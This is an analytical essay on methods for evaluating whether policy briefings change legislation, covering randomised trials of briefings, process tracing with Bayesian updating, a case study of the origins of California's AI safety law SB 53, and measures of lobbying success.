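Zelizer ran two trials of caucus discussion, in which first-term legislators talked over randomly chosen bills, and tracked those bills to the end of the process. *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023) reanalysed the data. Co-sponsorship of the discussed bills rose by 4.9 points among legislators who attended the meetings and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points among all legislators. It rose by 5.9 points among attenders from the opposite party to the bill's sponsor. That result is notable in a state with polarised parties, and it differs from the veterans' trial, where briefings mostly influenced sympathisers.

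The original study found that the discussed bills were no more likely to pass or attract amendments than the others. The data contain 6,633 pairs of legislator and bill, or roughly 67 bills if the chamber had 99 members, as in the veterans' trials. That is too few to detect a modest rise in the chance of passing, so discussion may still have had an effect. Even the effect on co-sponsorship depends somewhat on the method. When Lee-Whiting and colleagues allowed for signatures on the same bill being related, only three of their nine comparisons remained significant.

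A few additional co-sponsors would rarely decide a bill's fate. Zelizer attributes most of the failures among the veterans' bills to their cost, which briefing more members would not have reduced. One bill would have let students on a public scholarship take military training courses without losing their eligibility. It would have cost the state over $200,000 a year and probably failed for that reason.

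### Research language in Congress

*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in the US Congress that began before offices had written their bills. It tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme whose staff ask a congressional office what it is working on and what evidence it needs, then match it with a team of researchers they have trained. The meetings that follow can lead to fact sheets, testimony or comments on draft legislation. In 2019, 96 offices were randomly assigned to the programme, which focused on child and family policy, or to a control group that received publicly available research material.

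Over six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained research language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a bill on the subject, but Crowley and colleagues report in the preprint that 23.3% more of the offices in the programme introduced at least one bill with research language.

That figure could mean 23 percentage points or a relative increase of 23%. If the groups were equal in size, a 23-point gap would mean that about 77% of programme offices and 54% of control offices introduced such a bill, a difference of about 11 offices. A relative increase of 23% would mean a gap of 14 points, which would not normally be statistically significant in a trial this small. Percentage points seem more likely, because two of the researchers call the difference significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers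 and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

The published abstract reports the same findings as the preprint, without figures, and the later article repeats the preprint's main numbers. The article says offices in the programme were more than 20% "more likely" to write such bills, but a Penn State press release refers to over 20% more bills. The trial compared the number of offices with at least one such bill, and an office can introduce several. The preprint's percentages also fit 92 offices better than 96 (for example, 60 out of 92 is 65.2%), so four offices appear to be missing from the analysis.

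A bill can contain research language without changing policy. The coders looked for signs such as references to scientific evidence, statistical results and calls for new studies, so a bill could qualify by asking an agency to study a problem that its sponsor did not intend to solve. A bill that barred states from regulating AI developers could count as much as one that required audits, if both cited research. The measure also cannot distinguish an office that chose a remedy because of the evidence from one that chose the remedy first and then added a citation. Akerlof and colleagues found that such tactical use of research is common in Congress.

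The researchers have reason to care about the wording because, in their observational studies of past legislation, federal behavioural health bills that explicitly mentioned scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. But sponsors with experienced staff and a real chance of success may write longer, better-documented bills, which would produce the same correlation even if the citations persuaded no one. The trial does not show whether the additional research language helped any bill pass.

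Congressional staff also answered a survey about how they valued research. Offices in the programme rated conceptual use, or help in understanding an issue, 7% higher than the control group did (p = 0.04). Ratings of instrumental and tactical use did not differ significantly between the groups. Because the researchers compared three kinds of use, the one significant result is weak evidence.

These ratings cover what office staff thought of research in general. Staff who had just received months of free help may have answered favourably out of courtesy, though courtesy cannot easily explain the bills. However, the programme's staff wanted to build lasting relationships with offices, and six months may be too short for a change in thinking to show up in decisions.

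### Mayors who could act on their own

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial that came closest to measuring a change in policy. The researchers worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities, which was holding a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the sample to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes, explained which wording worked, and gave everyone a printed summary. In one of the studies, from Peru, a simple letter raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

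Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7% did. A mayor's attendance made a municipality 10.3 percentage points more likely to send them.

The 10.3 points are the effect on attenders. The effect of an invitation is smaller, because most invited mayors went elsewhere:

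10.3 × 0.379 ≈ 3.9 points

On this estimate, one more municipality used reminders for about every 26 mayors the association invited, which is a good result for an email and a conference seat. However, the standard error on the 10.3 points is 5.3, so the 95% range is about 0 to 21 points for attending and about 0 to 8 for being invited.

Hjort and colleagues measured adoption by asking officials over the phone. They found a similar effect whether they used the answers of mayors, who might want to please the association, or of finance officials, who had less reason to. Mayors in the control group reported reminders more often than finance officials did (36.7% versus 28.3%), so at least some of the answers may be wrong. Collecting a copy of the letter would have been a stronger check. They also emailed the printed summary to invited mayors who had missed the session. Few opened the link, but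 if any acted on it, the session would look more effective than it was.

Mayors and finance officials in the invited group also had more accurate beliefs about how well reminders work. This is consistent with the research having changed policy, but the trial cannot rule out simpler explanations. Some mayors may have learned at the session that reminder letters existed, or the session may have drawn attention to unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the association, with no studies behind it, might have worked as well. To test whether its evidence persuades anyone, a group would need a third set of officials who hear only the recommendation.

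The same team ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, using studies of programmes for young children. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 to see a study's results. They then moved their estimates towards the findings and gave larger studies more weight. The researchers found no general tendency to accept only welcome results, although about a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates.

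### How the trials differ

| Briefing | Messenger | Policy and its cost | Stage | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, first year | Caucus staffer | Popular benefits, modest cost | Bill already drafted | Co-sponsorship | +5 points |
| Veterans' bills, second year | Advocate or staffer | Same | Same | Co-sponsorship | No clear effect from either |
| College funding | Lobbyists | Budget items | Late | Tweets | No increase |
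| Education budget item | Lobbyist, at dinner | Budget item | During lobbying on the budget | Public support | +12 points |
| Caucus discussion | Fellow legislators | Members' own bills | Bill already drafted | Co-sponsorship and passage | More co-sponsors among attenders, no more laws |
| Help for congressional offices | Researchers | Child and family policy, varied cost | Before drafting | Research language | Probably +23 points |
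| Tax reminders | Mayors' association and universities | Cheap, uncontroversial | Whenever the mayor chose | Reported adoption | About +4 points per invitation |

The caucus staffer and the mayors' association both seem to have had some effect. This makes sense, since officials deal with a caucus or an association repeatedly and can punish it for misleading them. But the lobbyist who took legislators' staff to dinner was an outsider and had one of the largest effects. The trials also differed in several ways besides the messenger. The college lobbyists sent emails about budget items, while the Brazilian instructor spoke in person about a policy that neither helped anyone keep their seat nor threatened anyone's income. Only the second trial on veterans' bills changed the messenger while keeping the material the same, and its result was inconclusive.

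The largest effects were on the actions easiest for officials to take. An office can add a reference to research without upsetting anyone, and a legislator can praise an education programme without funding it. When researchers looked at whether bills passed, they found no effect.

### What might carry over to AI

Of these trials, Brazil's measured the outcome most like a decision, but the policy it tested was the least like AI regulation. A mayor could order reminder letters without needing a majority, no industry lobbied against them, and the money would arrive within the year. A law requiring audits of advanced AI models has to pass a legislature and imposes costs on some of the world's richest companies. If the law works, its main benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen, which no official can point to at the next election.

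Some AI measures are closer to reminder letters. For example, a state's technology department could add questions about security testing to the forms it uses to buy AI systems. Briefing the heads of such departments could plausibly have an effect like the one in Brazil, and an evaluator could check by collecting the forms. The same reasoning applies to a company where one executive can approve a cheap safeguard, but it gives little reason to think a briefing would persuade that executive to delay a profitable product.

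Whether briefings help pass a bill depends largely on which members they influence. Suppose an audit bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, and has 46 sure supporters, 40 sure opponents and 14 undecided members. If briefings mostly turn sympathisers into co-sponsors, as in the first veterans' trial, the bill could gain five co-sponsors and no votes. Under Zelizer's threshold explanation, briefings could also win votes, because undecided members are closest to the threshold on a floor vote. But the only contested vote in that trial was on the flawed bill, so there is very little evidence either way.

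Legislators in the first veterans' trial also heard only one side. An aide working on AI may hear a safety group argue for audits and a developer argue against them, and end up undecided, even though either briefing might have persuaded the aide on its own. A trial on AI would measure the effect of adding one more briefing to an existing debate. A programme needs to know that effect, but it would probably be less than 5 points.

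The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is also weaker. The Brazilian mayors heard the results of randomised studies of the exact policy they were considering. Someone briefing officials on catastrophic risk can offer test results, past incidents, forecasts and expert opinion, but no trial in which audits prevented a catastrophe. Officials who give more weight to larger studies should find this less persuasive, so a weak response would not mean that they were irrational or that the briefing was badly run. The flawed veterans' bill suggests that specific claims about a bill's wording can matter. An AI group may therefore have more success explaining that a bill's definition misses the most capable models than arguing about the probability of extinction.

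Effects may also be larger for AI, because many legislators have not yet taken a position on frontier models and a briefing could shape their first opinion. Tax collection and veterans' benefits were already familiar subjects. AI education programmes can also reach an office while it is still choosing what to propose, which is when Camp and colleagues think expertise may matter most. The congressional trial offers some support for this, since offices that had help before drafting wrote different bills. These advantages would shrink as the parties settle their positions and more lobbyists arrive.

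Most AI safety groups want a particular law, so legislators will probably see them as they saw the advocate or the college lobbyist. The groups could instead ask a bipartisan caucus, a legislature's own research office or an association of officials to give the briefing. But such bodies would usually insist on presenting objections and might refuse to recommend a bill. The veterans' caucus endorsed none of the sixteen bills its staffer explained. A group could test whether using an outside messenger is worthwhile by randomly assigning offices to hear the same fact sheet from its own staff or from the legislature's.

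Until someone runs such a trial, a 5-point rise in support is an optimistic assumption for a single briefing on a contested AI bill. That figure comes from a trial in which the cause was popular and had no organised opposition, the message came from someone inside the legislature, and showing support did not commit anyone to a vote. A group that plans its trial around a bigger effect will probably recruit too few offices to learn whether its briefings work.

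## Establishing the cause of a single law

A trial needs many offices or many bills, but an evaluator often wants to explain a single law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. It passed only once, under a governor who had vetoed a tougher bill a year earlier. To find out what shaped a law like this, an evaluator has to work out what evidence each possible cause would have left and then look for it, a method called process tracing.

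The claim "Our briefing led to the law" is too broad to test, because explaining different features of a law requires different evidence. For example, an email that supplied the wording of a clause does not help explain why the governor signed.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by whether an explanation requires it and whether anything else could easily have produced it. Suppose a nonprofit briefed a state senator's office on 10 March and claims that the briefing is why the senator's bill makes AI developers report safety incidents.

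| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A warm thank-you note from the senator's aide | The claim gains a little | The claim loses a little |
| Hoop | No draft from before 10 March contains the clause | The claim survives, but so do most of its rivals | The claim is almost certainly false |
| Smoking gun | An email in which the aide asks the bill's drafters to insert the nonprofit's text | The claim gains a lot | The claim loses little, because aides often use the phone |
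| Doubly decisive | The nonprofit's name beside the clause in a complete log of who asked for each change | The claim is almost certainly true | The claim is almost certainly false |

Few legislatures keep a log of who asked for each clause, so evaluators usually have to combine a hoop test with a smoking-gun test. Even with a log, they would know only who asked for the clause, not whether the law would have included it anyway, since another group might have asked for it a week later.

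The same fact can count against one causal claim but not another. If the clause was already in a February draft, the March briefing did not put it there, but it could have helped keep it there.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule turns these tests into arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, before seeing a piece of evidence, that the briefing caused the clause. Let *a* be the chance of finding that evidence if the briefing did cause the clause, and *b* the chance of finding it if the briefing did not. The new probability is:

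*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

Start at 30%. A thank-you note is 90% likely if the briefing caused the clause and 80% likely if it didn't, since aides are polite either way:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

Now suppose instead that the briefing used an unusual definition of "safety incident" and the same definition appears in the draft. That is 60% likely if the briefing caused the clause and 10% likely if it did not:

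(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

The definition is much stronger evidence than the note because it is six times as likely under one explanation as under the other, while the note is only about 1.1 times as likely. If the evaluator reads the draft and the definition isn't there, the same rule lowers the probability from 30% to 16%.

Some of these likelihoods can come from counting. If the nonprofit's log records thanks from 40 of the 50 offices that ignored its advice, the 80% is a measurement. For the definition, an evaluator can search bills by sponsors who never met the nonprofit and count how many use the same words. Other likelihoods are judgements. It helps to have several people outside the programme estimate these separately, before anyone knows what the search has found, and to publish the full range of their estimates.

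The arithmetic is easy to abuse because small changes in a guess can produce the desired answer. A senator who had already decided to require incident reports might copy the briefing's definition to save time, so the definitions could match even if the briefing didn't lead to the clause. If that possibility raises the chance of such a match from 10% to 30%, the result drops from 72% to 46%. The result also depends on the starting figure. If ten groups were pressing for incident reporting, 10% might be a fairer starting figure than 30%, and the matching definition would then raise it only to 40%.

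Counting the same evidence repeatedly causes an even larger error. The definition might appear in the draft, in a committee's summary of the draft and in the senator's press release about it. Treating these as three independent pieces of evidence would raise the probability from 30% to about 99%, although the summary and the press release only copy the draft.

### Finding the rivals and filling in the story

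Process tracing can only test explanations that someone has already thought of. Michael Scriven, a philosopher who worked on evaluation, proposed a method called general elimination. The evaluator lists everything that could have produced the result, works out what evidence each cause would normally leave, and rules out the causes whose evidence is missing. A clause copied from another state should resemble that state's text and come after it. A clause prompted by an accident should follow the accident, and the sponsor would probably mention it in speeches. The method fails if the real cause was never listed, or if it was something like a phone call, which leaves no evidence. Several causes may also remain, and the method doesn't show how much each one contributed.

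Contribution analysis, developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne, starts from the programme. Evaluators write down how the briefing was supposed to lead to the clause, including the assumptions behind each step and the other influences at work. They then check this account against the existing evidence, find its weakest step, collect more evidence on that step and revise the account. The result is a reasoned case that the programme was one of several causes, with its weak points marked. However, evaluators can adjust the account to fit almost any outcome, for example by saying that the briefing "laid the groundwork" when the senator doesn't adopt the clause. They can limit this by stating at the start which findings would make them abandon the claim.

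In outcome harvesting, a method associated with the evaluator Ricardo Wilson-Grau, evaluators collect changes that have already happened, write a short statement of who changed what and how the programme may have contributed, and ask people outside the programme to confirm or dispute it. This suits briefing programmes, whose effects can turn up in bills that nobody planned for. It usually produces a list of successes, because programme staff suggest most of the entries and the outsiders are often allies. The list is hard to interpret without the number of briefings given, since twelve changed clauses would be a far better result from 20 briefings than from 600.

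Evaluators can also interview insiders, such as committee staff, journalists and lobbyists on both sides, without telling them which group is being assessed. They might describe the study as being about technology policy and ask who shaped the bill. If 12 of 15 insiders mention a governor's panel and none mentions the nonprofit, the nonprofit's claim to have been a leading influence looks weak. This method removes much of the politeness that inflates ratings on feedback forms, but it measures reputation rather than actual influence. Insiders may never have heard about a phone call that changed a definition in the bill, and if all 12 read the same newspaper article, their answers amount to roughly one independent source. AI policy circles are also small enough that some insiders will guess who is paying for the interviews.

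### Memory, self-interest and missing failures

Officials do not reliably report why they made a decision. The mental health administrators whom Weiss interviewed could rarely say which study had influenced them, and a sponsor whose bill has passed has probably told a simplified version of its history many times. Interviewers get better answers if they ask soon after the decision, show the official dated drafts, and establish the order of events before asking about reasons. When an official's recollection conflicts with a document from the time, the document usually deserves more weight.

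Most of the private documents belong to people with something to gain. A nonprofit that claims credit for a clause will readily show the email that an aide forwarded, but may not mention the one showing that the office had already settled on the idea. The evaluator should ask for every message with the office over a fixed period and also approach the groups on the losing side. Official records often won't fill the gaps. The US Congress, for example, is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

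Schiff and colleagues' study of early state AI laws shows how much the public record can reveal. In 2019 Idaho passed a law on the scoring tools that courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the tools were unbiased. When opponents disputed that there was a problem, the sponsor, Representative Chaney, dropped that requirement but kept a duty to open the tools to public inspection, and the bill passed both chambers with bipartisan support. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, played a central part in drafting and amending the bill, though the law's text alone might suggest the influence of civil liberties groups. Bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, which the tools make easier. Direct involvement in drafting is close to a smoking gun for influence on the text. A civil liberties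 witness also seems to have helped by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

Two Colorado bills offer weak evidence that testimony from academics can win votes. No academics testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. Six testified in favour of a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, which won some Republican votes, including those of vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The academics may have made the difference, but two bills are too few to separate their effect from that of at least two other differences. Ten insurance associations had appeared against the first bill or asked for major changes to it, while only two witnesses opposed the second. An association of police chiefs also supported a pause in buying facial recognition technology.

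An Illinois House committee approved a 2019 bill on AI in job interviews without debate. This left almost no evidence for process tracing, which depends heavily on hearings.

All of these bills became law. The researchers chose enacted bills partly because they leave fuller records, and acknowledge that this choice excludes bills that partisanship killed. State legislatures considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. If academics had testified on 60% of the bills that passed, that would suggest influence only if they had testified on a smaller share of the bills that failed. Briefing programmes that publish case studies of their successes have the same problem.

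### How SB 53 took shape

California Senator Scott Wiener sponsored one AI safety bill that failed and another that became law. The failed bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training their largest models, keep the ability to shut those models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to oversee the rules. Opponents said the bill would hurt innovation, as did former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three prominent academics to lead a report on how the state should approach the most advanced AI.

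In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. The question is whether their report changed the contents of SB 53. The dates below come mainly from the bill's history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

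| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a single sentence of intent |
| 27 February | Wiener turns it into a bill mainly about whistleblowers |
| 18 March | The experts circulate a draft report |
| 28 May | The Senate passes the bill, 37 to 0 |
| 17 June | The experts publish the final report |
| 8 July | Wiener adds published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting |
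| 17 July | Amendments from an Assembly committee add audits from 2030 and exempt developers with revenue under $100 million |
| 2 and 5 September | Further amendments narrow the bill and remove the audits |
| 13 September | The Senate approves the final text, 29 to 8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

The expert report passes the basic hoop test because the main transparency duties were added to the bill three weeks after the report came out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted some disappointment among AI safety advocates that the February text had no reporting or auditing requirements. When Wiener expanded the bill, Encode AI (2025), one of its three sponsors, announced that the amendments would codify the experts' recommendations.

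Wiener had planned for the report before anyone could read it. The January text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) stated that the eventual law might include the working group's findings but would not be limited to them. This is good evidence that Wiener was waiting for the report, but weaker evidence that it changed his mind, since he may have been holding a place for provisions he already wanted.

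The timing of the bill's expansion is much better evidence that the report affected when Wiener acted than that it affected what he wrote. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% estimate that the report changed the bill's content, and thinks an expansion within a month of publication was 70% likely if it did and 30% likely if it did not. The timing raises the estimate to 70%. But if Wiener was waiting for political cover, he would have expanded the bill at about that time whatever the report recommended. Raising the 30% to 60% to allow for this reduces the final estimate to 54%.

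### Why the public credit proves little

Almost everyone involved linked the law to the report. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), Newsom's office described the law as building on the report's recommendations, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the experts. The three academics who led the work were more restrained, writing that the law "moves us towards" the report's principles.

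The people who publicly credited the report all had reasons to mention it. Newsom had commissioned it, and Wiener needed Newsom, who had vetoed his last attempt, to sign the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed the bill, quoted the report at length to argue for changes, while Anthropic cited it in a letter of support. When both sides quote the same document, much of the use is probably tactical. If public credit was 95% likely had the report shaped the bill and 85% likely had it not, that credit would raise a 50% estimate that the report shaped the bill to only 53%.

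Economic Security California Action, one of the law's sponsors, gave a different account on the day Newsom signed it. Its press release, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), described the law as the conclusion of a multi-year advocacy campaign that the group had helped to lead. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), issued the same day, said that the law followed the working group's recommendations. These accounts could both be true, since a campaign can keep attention on a subject while experts shape the text. But both come from press releases celebrating a victory, which limits their value as evidence of what caused the law.

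### The rival explanations

Wiener's earlier aims explain much of the law. SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections, safety protocols that developers would publish in redacted form, outside audits, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 53. California legislators had also heard the case for transparency before the experts started work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had opened an analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks.

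New York suggests what Wiener might have written without the California report. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, before Wiener's bill was finished and without a report commissioned by its governor. The comparison is imperfect because New York's legislators could have read the California draft. But Bommasani and colleagues mention that New York and Illinois were already considering bills that would have developers publish safety protocols. Some ideas therefore went from bills into the report, as well as from the report into bills.

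The veto best explains why SB 53 left out parts of SB 1047. SB 53 has no oversight board, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no duty to be able to shut one down. A sponsor who wanted Newsom's signature had good reason to drop all three, whatever the experts recommended. Newsom's stated objections explain the new text less well. He complained in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53 does much the same. The veto also led to the report, so the two are not entirely separate causes. An evaluator needs to know whether a veto without a report would have produced the same bill.

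**Company lobbying** is the most likely cause of the September changes. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, presented annual audits as a way to carry out the experts' advice on third-party assessment. A second analysis by the committee's staff, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made by 11 September "to address opposition concerns". These changes removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, ended contractors' protection as whistleblowers, and raised the threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million in annual revenue to $500 million. The second analysis is stronger evidence than a press release because staff wrote it at the time and gained nothing by crediting the opposition.

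The evidence for industry influence is still incomplete, because the analysis does not match each cut to the company or association that asked for it. Some changes also do not fit that explanation. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to singling out large developers, so they were probably not behind the higher revenue threshold. The bill also became broader in one respect, because the threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", so Newsom's office may have requested some of the changes.

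Companies also influenced the bill in a less adversarial way. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, released while the bill awaited signature, likewise described it as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments. The requirement to publish safety frameworks could easily have come from those commitments.

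### How much of SB 53 the report explains

The report's influence is easiest to see in details of SB 53 that neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act fully explains. Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and lets any member of the public do so. Committee staff also traced two provisions missing from the RAISE Act to the experts' recommendations: a public report on each new model, and a channel inside each company for raising concerns. None of these provisions is conclusive evidence of the report's influence, because many developers already published reports on their models and a drafter could have thought of public incident reporting independently.

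Legislators mostly did not follow the experts' advice where it met resistance. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) noted that the experts cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build powerful models. Legislators added a revenue threshold anyway, and then raised it. The audit requirement lasted less than two months. California later passed SB 813, which sets up voluntary assessments by independent organisations, and Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* credits the governor's panel with the idea. SB 813 could be a delayed effect of the experts' report, but only if McNerney was not already planning such a bill before they published it.

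| Feature of SB 53 | Did the report change it? | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the transparency duties in July 2025 | Very probably | The legislative calendar |
| Relying on transparency instead of SB 1047's stricter controls | Probably, as a contributing cause | The veto |
| Incident reports from the public, reports on each model, internal reporting channels | Probably for at least one of them | Existing company practice |
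| Published safety frameworks | Possibly | SB 1047 and the companies' own commitments |
| Whistleblower protection, CalCompute, the computing threshold | Probably not, though it may have affected details | SB 1047 |
| No audits, and a $500 million revenue threshold | No, since both went against its advice | Lobbying and the governor's office |

The report very probably contributed to SB 53's final form, but most of the bill's contents probably originated elsewhere. The report may have mattered most to the governor's decision to sign. He had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis and could accept a bill that followed his own experts' advice. Without that backing, he might have vetoed even a lighter bill. This is plausible, but no public document shows whether the report or other factors led him to sign, since SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047 and had the support of a leading AI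 company.

This case may not generalize to ordinary briefing programmes. Wiener had a strong reason to follow these experts because the governor, who would sign or veto his bill, had appointed them. A nonprofit giving him the same advice would not have had that advantage.

Private records could change these grades. If a draft from Wiener's office from before March 2025 already contained the July provisions, the report would have affected little except the timing. If the files contain a memo from late June that turns the experts' recommendations into clauses, "probably" could become "almost certainly" for those clauses. Interviews with Newsom's legislative staff, who would know what the governor had said he would sign, could do the same for the signature.

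## Comparing what regulators were asked for with what they adopted

Explaining SB 53, a single law, meant sifting evidence about one chain of events. Evaluators can make much broader comparisons using the drafts, public comments and final rules that regulators publish, or the European Commission's consultations on its proposals. They can check hundreds of requests against the texts that followed and see whether groups that wanted different things got different results. Most of this research is about lobbying in general, in fields other than AI.

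### Turning requests into scores

Suppose a nonprofit wants a regulator to make AI developers report safety incidents within three days. An evaluator would take four steps:

1. Record the request and its date before the regulator decides. Requests that people reconstruct afterwards tend to resemble whatever the regulator adopted.
2. Place the existing law, the draft and the final text on one scale, for example from 0 for no reporting duty to 100 for a three-day deadline. The coders should not know who asked for what.
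3. Score how far the text moved towards the request or away from it.
4. Do the same for other groups, including those that opposed the duty and those that never met the regulator.

The result measures preference attainment, the degree to which a final policy matches what a group asked for. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, used this formula:

*s* = |*x* − *R*| − |*x* − *O*|

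Here *x* is the group's preferred position, *O* is the outcome, and *R* is the reversion point, the policy that would apply if no new law passed. A positive score means policy ended up closer to the group's preferred position than it would have been without the law.

One of their cases was a limit on tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tightening (0), which was also the reversion point, and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). A Commission official placed the outcome at 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers 0 − 75 = −75.

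The reversion point, meaning the policy that would have applied without the law, matters because a group's distance from the outcome can be misleading. If one group wants 20, another wants 50 and the outcome is 35, both are 15 points away. But if the reversion point was 20, the first group lost 15 points and the second gained 15.

Dür and colleagues interviewed Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, which gave them 112 disputed issues and 1,043 group positions. Citizen groups gained more than five points in 65% of cases, and businesses in 39%. Citizen groups averaged about +25 and businesses about −2. Most of the proposals tightened regulation, which citizen groups tended to want and businesses tended to oppose, so some citizen groups might have scored just as well without lobbying. The researchers describe their results as success, not influence, because a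 group can get what it wants through luck.

A score also depends on knowing what a group really wants. A nonprofit that would settle for a ten-day deadline may ask for three days to leave room for bargaining. It may also win only a fifth of its requests but get the one it cares about most. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) warns about both problems. It concludes that preference attainment probably overestimates influence, while process tracing probably underestimates it because documents are missing, and suggests using the two methods together.

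### Matching words and counting citations

Another method detects text reuse by using software to search a final rule for wording that appears in a comment but not in the draft. Simple programs look for identical runs of words, and newer ones use language models to find paraphrases as well. How much a match should count depends on how likely the same wording was to appear anyway, as with the definition of "safety incident" in the previous section.

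*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies. Language models split the comments into claims and the rules into provisions, matched them, and judged whether the agency had adopted what the commenter wrote. Among comments matched to a provision that the agency modified, the agency took wording directly from 10.8% and addressed another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions new in the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%.

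Human reviewers confirmed 80% of the direct uptake labels in a sample. If that error rate holds throughout, the 10.8% becomes about 9% and the 26% about 21%. A larger problem is that the percentages cover only comments the system had already linked to a modified or new provision, and agencies left most of the surviving provisions unchanged. A nonprofit therefore cannot conclude that a comment has a one in ten chance of entering a rule. One stage of the matching also performed very poorly for the Food and Drug Administration and the road safety regulator, which oversee AI in medical devices and cars, although the test samples for those agencies contained few true matches.

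Citation tracking is simpler. US agencies have to respond to significant comments, so an evaluator can check which ones the final rule cites. Kinnard did this for comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The agency responded more to high-quality comments, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others. This result is mildly encouraging for programmes that help officials write detailed comments.

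An agency can cite a comment when rejecting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, particularly from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court. A programme that counts a citation of its comment as a success would therefore usually be wrong.

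The content of the reply is a much better guide. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies adopted the wording of 74% of the comments they agreed with and under 3% of the comments they disagreed with. Evaluators should therefore code the content of the agency's reply and check whether the text changed.

### Who gets what they ask for

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee analysed more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, but other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose.

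This result and the European one could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Dür and colleagues measured success against having no new law, while US commenters respond to a rule that the agency has already proposed. If businesses get half of a strict proposed rule removed, they have won compared with the proposal but lost compared with having no rule. An evaluator should choose the baseline before seeing the results, or report results against both.

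*Lobbying in the European Union* (Klüver, 2013) used text analysis of submissions to Commission consultations to study 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. Klüver found that lobbying success depended on the information, citizen support and economic power of a whole coalition, so studying groups individually was not enough. If 30 organisations ask for incident reporting and the regulator adopts it, all 30 get the same preference attainment score, regardless of how much each contributed.

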